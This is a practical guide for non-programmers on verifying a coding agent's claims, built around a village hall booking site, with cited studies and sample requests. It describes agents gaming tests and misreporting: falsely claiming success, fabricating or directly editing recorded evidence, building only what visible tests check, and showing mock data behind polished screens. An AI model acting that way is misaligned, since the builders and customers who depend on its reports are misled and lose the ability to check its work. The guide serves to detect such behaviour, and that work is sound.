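### Five questions for any artifact

Nobody knows the true probabilities for their own project, and a builder doesn't need to calculate them. The practical version of the formula is to ask how this artifact could exist if the feature were broken. Five narrower questions cover most of the answers:

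- Who produced it? An agent can write anything in a chat message, but it can't easily put an email in the builder's inbox without an email being sent.
- Who chose the case? An agent that picks the example can, knowingly or not, pick one that works.
- Which revision and environment does it show? Without an answer, the builder doesn't know what the artifact is evidence about.
- Does it reach the claimed outcome? If the claim is that customers receive a confirmation, the evidence has to end with a received confirmation, not with a message on the page.
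- Can someone else repeat it? A result that appears only when the agent is at the controls leaves fabrication and selection open.

The village hall agent's reply about Ottoline Pike, with its two screenshots and database row, does fairly well here, although the agent produced all three artifacts and chose the case itself. It named the environment, the development copy, but not the revision. The screenshots show the claimed outcome after a reload, but they don't rule out that the data was only in that browser's temporary memory. The database row does rule that out, if it's real.

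The reply's greatest strength is that the builder can repeat the check with a booking under another name. If that booking appears on a second device, the builder no longer relies on the agent's screenshots, so it matters much less whether they were genuine.

How much each question matters depends on the change. It hardly matters who chose the case when the change is to a button's colour. But for a rule that keeps customers' bookings private, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on which case was chosen, because the site will look fine to any customer who only opens their own page.

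### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have the same problem as the builder. They must judge a company's accounts largely from records the company supplies, and their profession has written down which evidence deserves more trust. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, separates relevance, which is how closely the evidence relates to the claim, from reliability, which depends on the source and the circumstances. Good evidence needs both, since an authentic screenshot of the wrong feature is reliable but doesn't show whether the right one works.

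On reliability, the standard gives several general rules that carry over well:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. For the builder, the email provider's own delivery record beats the agent's statement that the email went out.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. Opening the bookings table beats reading a copy of it in the chat.
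- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted versions. A screenshot is a copy of a screen that the builder can often open.

An auditor can never support a conclusion only by asking the company's staff. Watching staff carry out a procedure is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. For the builder, the equivalent is watching the agent give a demonstration. In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out a procedure that staff performed, much as a builder might try the software personally. PCAOB also rules out projecting results from specially chosen items to the whole, even when the auditor chose them. Similarly, three successful bookings on quiet weekdays don't establish that booking works on busy Saturdays.

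For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a new PCAOB rule covers outside records that reach the auditor through the company being audited, such as an electronic bank statement that the company forwards (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must find out where the record came from and test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. Builders face the same problem when an agent pastes a payment company's response into the chat. The payment company may be trustworthy, but the text has passed through the agent, which could have changed it. Builders can avoid this by logging in to the payment company's website and reading the record there.

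Auditors don't have to be experts in spotting forged documents, but the PCAOB expects them to change their procedures or carry out further ones if something suggests that a document isn't authentic. The same approach is sensible for builders, because examining a screenshot for signs of tampering is hard and mostly pointless when they can open the page.

The comparison with an audit is imperfect because an auditor can usually treat a bank as independent of the company, whereas a coding agent often has write access to the database, the logs and the tests. The agent could insert a booking for Ottoline Pike into the bookings table without using the booking page. The builder would then find an original record, in the right database, obtained directly, and the booking page might still be broken. An original record is therefore weaker evidence here than in an audit. A booking the builder makes personally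 avoids this problem because the builder knows how that record was created.

### When the evidence is missing

According to the Financial Reporting Council's UK audit standard, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the absence of information can itself be audit evidence, for instance when management refuses to provide a statement the auditor has requested. Similarly, if a user asks a coding agent for a screenshot and a database row and it provides only the screenshot, the missing row can be evidence.

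The economist Paul Milgrom worked out a strong version of this idea in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). For example, sellers might have goods with quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller can show a certificate of the score or stay quiet, but can't forge a certificate. If buyers assume that a quiet seller's goods are average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by showing the certificate. Buyers then realise that the quiet sellers score at most 50 and average 25, so sellers above 25 now gain by showing theirs. This repeats until every seller except the worst has a reason to show the certificate, so buyers can assume that a quiet seller's goods score 0.

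Applied to the agent, the argument would be that it would have sent the database row if the row supported its claim. With the illustrative numbers for the screenshot, a missing screenshot also counts against the claim, and more strongly than a screenshot would count for it. If a working site yields a screenshot 95% of the time and a broken one 60% of the time, a missing screenshot has a likelihood ratio of 5/40, or 1 to 8. Starting from even odds, that lowers the probability that bookings survive to 11%.

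But Milgrom's argument assumes that the seller can't forge the certificate, knows the score, knows what the buyer wants, and discloses or withholds the score to get the best price. A coding agent may not meet these conditions. Agents sometimes forge evidence, and an agent may never have checked the database. It might also leave out a row because it has no access to that database, because a summary of a long session dropped the request, or because nobody asked.

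It isn't clear that agents choose what to leave out in this way. Training may push them towards reports that look successful, which would have a similar effect without any plan, but many omissions are probably just oversights. The formula doesn't depend on motive, only on how often the evidence is missing when the work succeeds and when it fails. If an agent has no tool for taking screenshots, a screenshot will be missing whether the site works or not, so the ratio is 1 and the builder can conclude nothing from its absence. If the agent has the tool, had a clear request, and supplied screenshots for every other feature, the missing one deserves suspicion.

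When there is a gap in the evidence, it usually makes sense to ask about it once and treat the claim as unproven in the meantime. Another "everything works" isn't a useful answer, but "I couldn't open the production database" is, because the builder then knows what still needs checking.

### The main kinds of artifact compared

The table applies to an agent with ordinary access to the project's code and data. The last column covers only what someone who can't read code can confirm.

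| Artifact | How an agent can fake it | How an agent can select it | What a non-coder can confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement in the work report | Writes it without doing the work | Mentions successes and leaves out failures | Nothing from the statement alone, only the things it refers to |
| Screenshot | Makes a page that displays the expected result with nothing behind it | Captures the one case, or the one moment, that looks right | Whether the same screen appears at the same address after the same steps |
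| Recording | Records a page running on invented data or a mock | Records several attempts and sends the successful one | Whether the same steps work with the builder's own input |
| Live demonstration by the agent | Prepares the data or the responses beforehand | Follows a route that it knows will work | Whether a value the builder supplies during the demonstration turns up where it should |
| Builder's own trial | Makes the page repeat the fresh value without saving it | Suggests only easy cases for the builder to try | Whether this case works, in this environment, at this moment |
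| Log | Types the lines, or has the program write "email sent" without sending one | Quotes the lines without errors | Whether the builder's own action appears in the log at the right time |
| Database query result | Types the rows, or inserts them without using the application | Writes a query that leaves out the bad rows | Whether a fresh value entered on the page appears in the right database |
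| Test result | Invents the output, or changes the test so that it can't fail | Runs or reports only the tests that pass | Whether a new run gives the same result, and which tests it skipped |
| Result from continuous integration (CI), a service that runs tests on its own machines | Weakens the tests or the service's settings | Leaves difficult tests out of the run | Whether the service's own page shows a pass for the current revision |
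| Outside service's record, such as a received email | Sends the email separately from any booking | Uses the one address or card that works | Whether the email or payment follows from the builder's own booking |

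## Asking for evidence before the work starts

Before the agent changes anything, a builder can decide who chooses the test case, which copy of the site it runs on, and what counts as success. This takes four steps: turning the requirement into a test that could fail, writing down the expected result, naming the artifact to send as evidence, and saying who will run the check.

A small change, such as a new button colour, needs less evidence. *Review Proof Not Just Code*, a practitioner's guide, recommends asking for the smallest trustworthy evidence that the change works and warns against demanding heavyweight artifacts for tiny changes.

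### Turning a requirement into a result that could fail

"Bookings should work properly" is hard to check because no particular screen or email would prove it wrong. A usable requirement names something the builder could look for and fail to find. The village hall's four requirements might become:

| Requirement | Expected result | Artifact to ask for | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A booking survives a reload | A booking made on a laptop appears on a phone after the laptop's browser is closed | Screenshots from both devices and the row from the bookings table | Agent, then builder with a new name |
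| A confirmation email arrives | An email with the right date and time reaches the builder's inbox within five minutes | The email itself | Builder |
| No two customers can book the same slot | The second customer sees a refusal, and the table holds one booking for the slot | Screenshots of both final pages and all rows for that slot | Agent, then builder on two devices |
| One customer cannot see another's bookings | A second customer who opens the web address of the first customer's booking sees a refusal | A screenshot of the refusal and the server's reply | Agent for the server's reply, builder for the page |

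This step may be the hardest for people who don't program, because they don't know which failures are likely. For larger features, Anthropic's *Best practices* suggests asking Claude to interview the user first, since Claude may raise unusual cases the user hasn't considered. OpenAI's *Best practices* gives similar advice for Codex. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* recommends describing the check in plain English, as if to a new teammate, or asking Claude to draft it and then editing the draft.

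An agent may draft a check that is too easy, but at least it can't choose one that its code already passes if it hasn't written the code yet. The builder should read the draft and ask whether a broken site could pass the check.

### Why the standard comes first

Suppose the builder doesn't specify what evidence the agent should provide, and the agent finds that the booking page loads and accepts a booking but lets a second customer take the same slot. The agent can truthfully report, "I tested the booking page and it accepts bookings," and the builder can't tell from this that a result is missing. Such a report is weak evidence because an agent can nearly always find something that works. If the builder has asked in advance to see the second customer's screen, it will be obvious if the agent leaves it out.

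The tool makers give a more practical reason. Anthropic says that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that without a check to run, it has no other signal that it is finished. OpenAI recommends putting a "Done when" line in the request, and says Codex can test and review its own work only if it knows what "good" looks like.

But an agent can meet a fixed standard without solving the problem. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites, where a "flush" command that should have sent waiting text onward immediately had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B made the program flush after every piece of text it wrote, but left the command itself broken. The official test still passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then gave the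 command, the repair failed.

For the village hall, "Ottoline Pike is in the bookings table" has the same weakness, since the agent could add her directly. The expected result should name the action that causes it, such as a customer booking through the page. It also helps if the builder gives the agent the rule but withholds the name and slot they will use for the final check.

### A weak request and a strong one

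A weak request for the double-booking rule would be:

> Stop people double-booking the hall. Make sure it works.

The agent could grey out taken slots in the calendar, see that they look right, and report success. A stronger request would be:

> Two customers must not be able to book the same slot, even if both opened the calendar before either pressed "Book". Work only in the development copy. Before you change anything, show me the problem by opening the booking page as two customers, choosing the same free slot for each, and pressing "Book" as the first customer and then as the second. Send me a screenshot of each final page and every row for that slot in the bookings table. If you can't reproduce the problem, stop and tell me. Then fix it and repeat the same steps with a new slot. The work is done when the first customer sees a confirmation, the second sees "Someone has just taken this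 slot", and the table holds one booking for that slot. Make the bookings through the page, not by editing the database, and don't change the steps to make the check pass. I'll repeat the check on my phone and laptop with names and a slot I choose. List anything you didn't check.

The first sentence describes a case where a greyed-out calendar fails. Naming the development copy keeps test bookings out of the hall's real diary and lets the builder know which environment the evidence comes from. Asking for every row prevents the agent from showing only the first customer's booking.

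Seeing the failure first shows that these steps can detect the fault. If they produced a refusal even before the repair, a refusal afterwards wouldn't show that the repair worked. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* describes a version for programmers, who ask Claude to reproduce the bug as a test, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, save the test, and only then ask for a repair that leaves the test unchanged. The reason matters because a test can also fail when a page won't load. For a new feature, the first failure shows little more than that the feature doesn't exist yet.

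The sources differ on who should do the final check. Anthropic points out that reviewing evidence is faster than rerunning the verification, and works for sessions nobody watched. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, wants the agent to prove its changes first, but says programmers must also see the code do the right thing themselves. Willison's rule is better for a builder who can't read code, at least where a failure would affect customers, because the evidence Anthropic relies on comes from the agent itself.

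If the builder's own check passes, the site refuses a second booking that arrives after the first. But two people who press "Book" at the same instant might still both get the slot, because the server could find it free for both before saving either booking. The agent should test this case separately or list it as unchecked.

Builders don't need to retype the general parts each time. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Codex reads one called AGENTS.md. Anthropic suggests including an instruction there to run the checks before reporting a task complete and to paste the output. The file should be short, because Anthropic warns that Claude ignores instructions in a bloated one. Even a short file doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs automatically, can stop the agent from finishing until a check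 passes, although Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent eight times in a row.

### What the report should contain

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the revision or artifact it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. For the double-booking rule, a report in this form might read:

| Part | Example |
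| --- | --- |
| Claim | A second customer can't book a slot that someone has already taken |
| Revision | 4e1b7c2, in the development copy |
| Conditions | Two customers with the calendar open; the second pressed "Book" ten seconds after the first |
| Supporting record | Two screenshots and all rows for Saturday at 4 pm, attached |
| Not checked | Both customers pressing at the same instant; the production copy |

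The revision is the short code that the project's version-control system gives each saved version. Including it helps expose mix-ups. In one case Yang and colleagues studied, an agent said a fix was already in a set of changes, but the project had accepted that set more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

The agent should put the record beside the claim and include enough of it to make its meaning clear. Another agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." That line shows that the check ran but doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

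A report can reach the correct verdict and still contain errors. Gao asked two models to judge software checks and state what the results established, sometimes without giving them the check records. All 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. A builder who asks only whether the check passed would miss these errors.

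The "Not checked" line should also have its own place. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked agents' work, for example by making files read-only, and let the agents hand the problem to a person on a structured ticket. An AI judge rated 3,149 tickets. Nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including what it had verified. The ticket had fields for the obstacle and the help but, as Chen and colleagues describe it, none for progress. They recommend asking for progress explicitly.

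### Questions to paste when a report arrives

For reports that arrive without this structure, Yang and colleagues suggest an acceptance question for each of the four kinds of error they found. In plain wording, a builder could paste:

- **For "it's done":** "List everything I asked for. For each item, say what you did to check it and what happened. List separately anything you didn't check."
- **For a number or test result:** "Show me the full output that this came from, including any warnings."
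- **For evidence about a particular copy:** "Which revision and which copy of the site does this come from? Are customers using that revision now?"
- **For an explanation of a fault:** "What did you observe that rules out other causes? If you're guessing, say so."

The answers are still statements by the agent, but they turn a vague assurance into something the builder can look up or try. Yang and colleagues recommend asking routinely, not just when something looks suspicious, and concentrating on claims that decide what goes live. If the agent then withdraws a claim, it should also say which parts of the work are still valid and what would confirm the rest.

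### Does asking reduce false claims?

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They wrote 100 tasks that each included a tool failure, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment. Six models read each request and the failure, then replied twice under each of three sets of instructions. Human raters scored the resulting 3,600 replies.

| Instructions | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful reply |
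| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also make no unsupported claims, and disclose limitations | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The general instruction to disclose limitations cut the false success rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

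The prompts' wording may matter. Among the first three models tested, tasks that forced a choice between given answers produced false success 85% of the time under the basic instructions, while neutral tasks produced almost none. The tasks also differed in content, so wording may not fully explain the gap. Still, asking "Is it fixed, yes or no?" is risky if the agent can't also answer "I couldn't check."

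These results are encouraging, but the tasks were much simpler than building a website. Most had one step, and the failure was plainly visible. The experiment had no tasks in which the tool succeeded, so it can't show whether the four fields make agents deny real successes. The four-field version also changed several things at once, so it's unclear whether the fields themselves made the difference. On the long reviews that Smyth and colleagues assigned, asking agents how they had scoped the work didn't prevent misleading reports.

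For longer work, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but gives no figures. The instruction is still worth including because it takes little effort to add.

Some overclaiming starts with misleading records that the agent reads, which a better report format can't fix. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents whose tools described results misleadingly overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error. Clearer tool wording cut overclaims about scope to 8% and about completeness to zero, but errors about where an identifier came from remained at 94%.

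Yang and colleagues say the effect of their proposed report format on recipients' decisions has yet to be tested. The nearest evidence comes from older research on other kinds of AI advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher, and a review which found that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. These findings favour reports with a link to open or steps to repeat. But a tidy table could also make a builder less inclined to check, and the existing studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

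## Screenshots and recorded demonstrations

A builder can judge a screenshot or a two-minute video without knowing any code, and several coding agents now send them unprompted. Both are good evidence of how a page looks and responds, but much weaker evidence of what the code behind it does.

### How an agent records its own work

To take a screenshot of a web page, the agent needs a program that controls a browser. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison calls Microsoft's free tool Playwright the most powerful of these programs. Willison's own tool, Rodney, takes typed commands that let the agent start Chrome, open a web address, click a button, save a screenshot and close the browser. Willison usually prompts the agent to look at the screenshots too, since current models can interpret images.

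Instead of looking at a screenshot, an agent can check a page by reading its structure, the underlying list of headings, buttons and text boxes. In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk about Replit's agent, Catasta (2025) says the agent mostly tests applications through code and uses screenshots only as a fallback, because they are slower and more expensive. But a page's structure can be correct even when one component covers another on the screen.

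Asking a coding agent for a screenshot can improve its work as well as its report. In the comments on jberthom's *Show HN* post about ProofShot, a recording tool, a programmer described how Codex kept saying it had fixed a chat window that scrolled off the screen, though the window was still broken. Codex fixed it only after the programmer told it to open the page in a browser and look, and even then it took a few tries.

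Video takes more preparation. Willison (2026), in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*, describes a tool that reads a storyboard, or list of browser actions, and films Playwright carrying them out. In the example, GPT-5.5 wrote a storyboard for a feature that adds several rows to a database table at once:

1. Start a development server with a demo database that the agent has just created.
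2. Open the page for a table of tasks and click through to the new form.
3. Type in three invented tasks.
4. Press save, wait for the words "Previewing 3 rows", press save again and wait for "3 rows inserted".
5. Close the form and wait for one of the new tasks to appear in the table.

The storyboard also includes short pauses so viewers can follow. None of this is improper, since Willison had asked for a demo database, but the agent chose the steps, supplied the data and ran the copy of the software shown in the video.

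An agent can also put screenshots in a document with the commands it ran. Willison built Showboat for this and introduced it with Rodney in February 2026. The agent adds one section at a time. The `note` command adds an explanation, `image` adds a picture, and `exec` runs a command and adds both the command and its output. A builder can tell the agent to run `uvx showboat --help` and then use Showboat to demonstrate the new feature.

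### What the products attach

Google (2025) launched its development platform Antigravity with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". It argued that delegating work requires trust, but scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious, so the agent should produce things that a user can check at a glance. Google uses "artifacts" more broadly than this reference does, to include task lists and plans, which describe what the agent intends to do and are not evidence that anything works.

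The walkthrough, a document the agent writes after coding, is the most useful of Antigravity's artifacts for a builder. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent starts the server, may open a browser to try the application, and then summarises what it did. The walkthrough can include a screenshot or recording, and the user can comment directly on the picture to request a change. Without a screenshot or recording, the walkthrough is just a longer work report. The AI Engineer conference (2025) describes a version in which a Gemini model clicks and scrolls through the application and returns a screen recording with the code changes.

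Google's argument is persuasive for someone who couldn't interpret the raw log. But a walkthrough is the agent's own account, so the builder should keep the transcript in case someone needs to check a disputed point.

Other products provide similar evidence, according to Replit's *App Testing*, Cursor's *Capabilities* and Cognition's guide to the coding agent Devin, *Testing & Video Recordings*. Cursor attaches its evidence to a pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting approval.

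| Product | What the builder receives | What to know about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antigravity | A walkthrough, sometimes with a screenshot or recording | The agent doesn't always open a browser |
| Replit | A video replay of the browser test, divided into sections | The agent decides when to test and may enter mock data. Testing covers only some kinds of web application and is off in Lite mode |
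| Cursor | Screenshots, videos and references to logs | The builder can take over the agent's remote desktop and try the software there |
| Devin | A short video of the main route through the feature | Devin adds labels, zooms in on clicks and shortens idle time |
| ProofShot, a free add-on for agents such as Claude Code and Codex | One web page containing video, screenshots, errors and server logs | The agent doesn't decide whether the test passed |

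Devin sends its test plan before recording a video, so the builder can add a case that might fail. Cognition describes the video as a quick sanity check of one flow and recommends other tests for wider coverage.

In *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the agents usually attached broken video files. A broken video isn't evidence, so a builder who receives one should ask again. It's best to keep real customers out of recordings, because if a Cursor user chooses to show artifacts in GitHub pull requests, anyone with the link can open them without signing in.

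### Why video usually beats a still

Forestwalk, a software company, argues for video in *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos*, based on its experience with Claude and Codex agents. It found that screenshots helped only a little, because a page that looks plausible in a still can flicker, confuse people or play needless animations in use. The company wants a demo video for every change that affects the user's experience. It would also like a preview copy that people can try, but says that opening one for every tiny fix takes too long.

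A video of the village hall site also connects an action to its result. Two screenshots labelled "before reload" and "after reload" could come from different attempts, or from different copies of the site. In a continuous recording, the builder can watch the agent enter the booking, reload the page and find the booking again.

Editing removes some of this advantage. If Devin shortens the idle time, a booking that takes 40 seconds to save may look instant. Cognition's examples of on-screen labels include "Feature confirmed working", which is an assurance, so the builder should judge the feature by what the rest of the screen shows.

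Forestwalk doesn't report how many faults the videos caught, and it says that no automation replaces a team using the product. It claims that videos reveal problems earlier and let small fixes through faster, which is plausible even if the videos miss many faults.

### What a polished screen can hide

Catasta calls features that exist only on the screen "painted doors", such as a button with nothing connected to it or a page that displays mock data instead of records from the database. In internal evaluations, Replit found that more than 30% of features were broken when its agent first connected them, and that almost every application had at least one broken feature. These findings are consistent, since about 97% of applications with ten features would have at least one broken feature if each feature independently had a 30% chance of being broken.

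Catasta gave no sample size or method, and the figures describe features before the agent had tested and repaired them. They are a reason to distrust an attractive first version, but they can't be used to estimate how many finished features fail. Replit also found that users didn't want to test an application by clicking through it, so a painted door can easily go unnoticed.

The bookings that make a calendar look convincing may be invented. The agent may have typed them into the page's code, much as Jason Lemkin's database was filled with fictional people. Changing the data helps to expose this. If the hall's summary page reports 37 bookings this month, the builder can ask for a recording in which the agent adds one through the booking page and reloads the summary. If the number was typed into the page, it would stay at 37.

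Willison's video example contains a harmless mock. Its storyboard replaces the browser's clipboard with a few lines of code that store and return text. The recording shows the agent pressing a copy button and the page displaying "Copied", which demonstrates that the button responds, but not that copying works in a customer's browser. The storyboard then types the rows in instead of pasting them, so the rest of the video doesn't test copying either. There may be a good technical reason for the mock, since browsers restrict access to the clipboard. But viewers can't see it in the recording, so the builder should ask which parts of the system were mocked.

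A recording of one successful attempt doesn't show that a site works every time or handles other cases. If bookings survive a reload only one time in three, an agent that records five attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one success (1 − (2/3)^5), and that recording will look the same as one from a site that always works. Because Devin focuses on a single main flow, its video may also show a perfect booking when nobody has tried to book a slot that is already taken. The builder can ask for recordings of the failed attempts too, and of a booking that the site should refuse.

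A genuine screenshot can show the wrong page. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a card describing an AI model to show the reason for an error without anyone having to hover over it. The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the reason would now appear in the card. Separate code produced the card, and the agent changed that code only later. A screenshot of the edited list would have been genuine, and a user who had forgotten what the card looked like might have accepted it. To avoid this, the user can send the agent a screenshot of the page to change, with its web address, and ask for a recording that starts there.

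Yang and colleagues' dropdown case is harder to catch. The agent updated a form but not the page's own add and edit controls, so a video of the form would have shown a working dropdown. The builder could ask the agent to list every place where a user can enter the same information and to visit each one in the recording. The agent might miss a place, but the builder can compare the list with the page.

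Another agent in the same study reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", where more entries load as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. A screenshot of the top of the list could match either design. A recording of the agent scrolling to the bottom without clicking anything would show which one it had built, so the builder should ask for a recording of the specific behaviour the agent claims.

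A recording can also show software that differs slightly from what the builder receives. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* (Nelle and Robbins) describes an agent that filmed itself checking links on a page that a setting normally kept hidden. The agent bypassed the setting for the test and restored it before handing over the work. It also merged its changes with other people's and resolved the conflicts. These steps are ordinary practice and may have caused no problems, but the recording doesn't show that a user can reach the page in the delivered version. For an important change, the agent should make the recording after the last edit.

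### When agents edited the record

Showboat's "exec" command is supposed to make fabrication harder, because the tool runs the command and records the output itself. But the finished document is an ordinary text file. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, Willison (2026) reports seeing agents edit that file directly instead of using Showboat. The document could then show output for commands that never ran or that returned something else.

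Willison doesn't say how often this happened or whether any of the edited outputs were false. The post links to a public issue about the problem but describes no fix. In the later guide to manual testing, Willison says that "exec" is designed to "discourage" agents from writing down what they hoped had happened. "Discourage" is a fair word, since Showboat lets an agent record real output but doesn't prevent it from making up results.

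Showboat's "verify" command could help. PyPI's *Create executable documents that demonstrate an agent's work*, the tool's download page, describes it as a way to rerun all the commands in a document and confirm that the outputs still match. Willison was "not entirely convinced" by its design. It works best for commands that give the same output each time. If a document demonstrates a booking for Saturday at 2 pm, rerunning it should produce a refusal because the slot is now taken. The builder or a second person should also run "verify" themselves, since an agent's report that it passed is another assurance.

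Within about a week, Willison added remote publishing, which lets Showboat send each section to a server as the agent creates it (*14 posts tagged “showboat”*, 2026). If the agent can't edit the server's copy, the builder can compare it with the final file and spot later changes. Willison presents the feature as a way to follow a demonstration live, though, not as a defence against cheating.

Neither feature helps if the command doesn't check anything. An agent can use "exec" to run a command that only prints "All bookings saved", and Showboat will accurately record that output. A builder who can't read commands can ask what each one does, but checking the site for the booking is more useful.

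### One recording for the booking site

The request below combines a new value, a reload and a refused double booking. The builder should make up the name and choose the slot only after the agent says the work is finished.

> Don't change any more code. In the development copy, record the whole screen in one video, with no cuts or speed changes. Show the revision at the start. Open two browser profiles side by side, each signed in as a different customer, with both web addresses visible. Open the calendar in each and show that Sunday at 11 am is free in both. As the first customer, book that slot under the name Mabel Thistlewood, wait for the confirmation, and reload the page so I can see the booking again. Don't reload the second window. As the second customer, press "Book" for the same slot and keep the result on screen for five seconds. Then book Sunday at 3 pm as the second customer,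 and open that customer's list of bookings. Use the real booking page and the development database, and tell me about any mocks. If an attempt fails, send me that recording too.

Some tools film only a single page. In that case, the agent can make two recordings, provided that both start before the first customer presses "Book" and continue to the end. The builder can then check these moments:

| Moment | What to look for | What it could expose |
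| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | The address and revision match the work report | A recording of another copy or an older revision |
| Both calendars | Sunday at 11 am is free in each window | A refusal that comes from an earlier booking |
| Reload | The page visibly reloads, and the name, date and time are unchanged | A booking that existed only on the page |
| Second customer presses "Book" | That window still offers the slot, and a refusal follows | A site that only greys out taken slots |
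| Booking for 3 pm | The site accepts it | A site that refuses every second booking |
| Second customer's list | It contains 3 pm but not 11 am | A refusal message on a booking that the server saved anyway |

The separate browser profiles matter because two tabs in one profile can share stored data, so the second tab might reject the slot only because the browser has stored the first booking. With separate profiles, if the second customer can't book 11 am but can book 3 pm, the first booking most likely reached the server.

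If everything in the table checks out, the recording is good evidence that this revision can keep a booking through a reload and refuse a later attempt at the same slot. It doesn't show that the confirmation email arrives, that customers can't see each other's bookings, that the production copy behaves the same way, or what happens when two customers press "Book" at the same instant. The stored rows would provide separate evidence of what the server saved.

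The fresh name also protects less here than in the builder's own trial, because the agent knew the name and the slot before it began filming and could have prepared a page that gives the right answers for both.

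## Trying the running application yourself

In a recording like the one of Mabel Thistlewood's booking, the agent chooses the device and the time. Builders who make a booking on the site themselves choose both, as well as the input, so they are less likely to mistake a broken site for a working one.

When the builder tries the site on their own phone, the agent can't have left a booking in the browser's memory or switched on a hidden page there. The site also has to work at that moment, even if the agent needed five attempts the day before.

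### Fresh values

If the builder invents a hard-to-guess value at the moment of checking, it can't be in anything the agent prepared earlier. "Barnaby Quillfeather 4907" is almost certainly not in the sample data, whereas "John Smith" may be. If the builder picks the four digits at random, even a page prepared with the right name has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching them.

Unusual numbers also make good test inputs. In *VideoVIBE*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded people using web pages that AI systems had generated from a single request. On a page for transferring money, the tester typed 33332 as the amount, and the next screen showed a transfer of $500,000. If the tester had typed 500,000, the page would have looked correct. One of three AI models that reviewed the recording reported that all the controls worked as expected.

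A page can still display a fresh value without saving it. The builder should therefore enter the value in one place and look for it in another, preferably on a second device that doesn't share the first one's memory.

It also helps to keep some checks secret until the work is finished. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web table as a library, a package of parts that other programs can reuse. Their 222 automatic tests operated a demo page. In 11 runs, the agent ran these tests while it worked and could see their names and results, but not their code. Its finished work passed 221 or 222 tests every time. But in seven of those runs, at least one of the four functions the researchers audited worked only in the demo page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built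 real libraries that passed only 148 to 189 tests.

The agents with access to the tests built what the tests covered, which is a good reason not to announce every check in advance. But an unannounced trial of the application wouldn't have exposed the missing library, because the demo pages worked and someone clicking through them would have found little wrong.

### Seven steps on the booking site

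For this trial, the builder needs a phone, a laptop and two customer accounts with different email addresses, preferably including a friend's. The bookings are real, so the builder should warn the hall committee, choose slots several months away and cancel the bookings afterwards.

| Step | False claim it would expose | How the failure would look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. On a phone the agent doesn't control, open the address that customers use | "The new version is live" | The old page appears, or nothing loads |
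| 2. Book a free slot under a fresh name | "Customers can book the hall" | The button does nothing, or the confirmation shows a different name or time |
| 3. Reload the page, then sign in as the same customer on the laptop | "Bookings are saved" | The booking disappears, or appears only on the phone |
| 4. Sign in as the second customer on the laptop and open the web address of the first customer's booking | "Customers can't see each other's bookings" | The fresh name appears |
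| 5. Open the calendar on both devices, choose the same free slot, and press "Book" on the phone and then on the laptop | "Nobody can double-book" | Both devices show a confirmation |
| 6. Type yesterday's date instead of picking a date from the calendar | "The site rejects invalid dates" | The site confirms a booking for a day that has passed |
| 7. Look in both customers' inboxes | "Customers receive a confirmation" | The page announces an email that never arrives |

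The address comes first because the other results apply only to the copy the builder tested. An address that starts with "localhost" refers to whichever device opens it, so a site that runs only on the builder's computer won't open at that address on a phone.

While making the booking, the builder should also press the other buttons on the page. *VISTA* (2026) audited web applications that 12 AI systems had built from visual designs. An automatic probe found at least one control that didn't respond in 90.1% of the scored applications. A probe may miss a response that a person would notice, but the figure is high enough to make checking the other buttons worthwhile.

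After the reload, the booking must have the same name, date and time as before. Vir and colleagues found that all three systems they tested built image galleries that stored a user's favourites by position, so after a reload the saved favourites could be different pictures. The builder should also look for the booking on the site's other pages, such as the hall's monthly summary. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents on web applications that grow over several requests, the weakest model often gave each page its own copy of the data, so information added in one request never reached pages added later.

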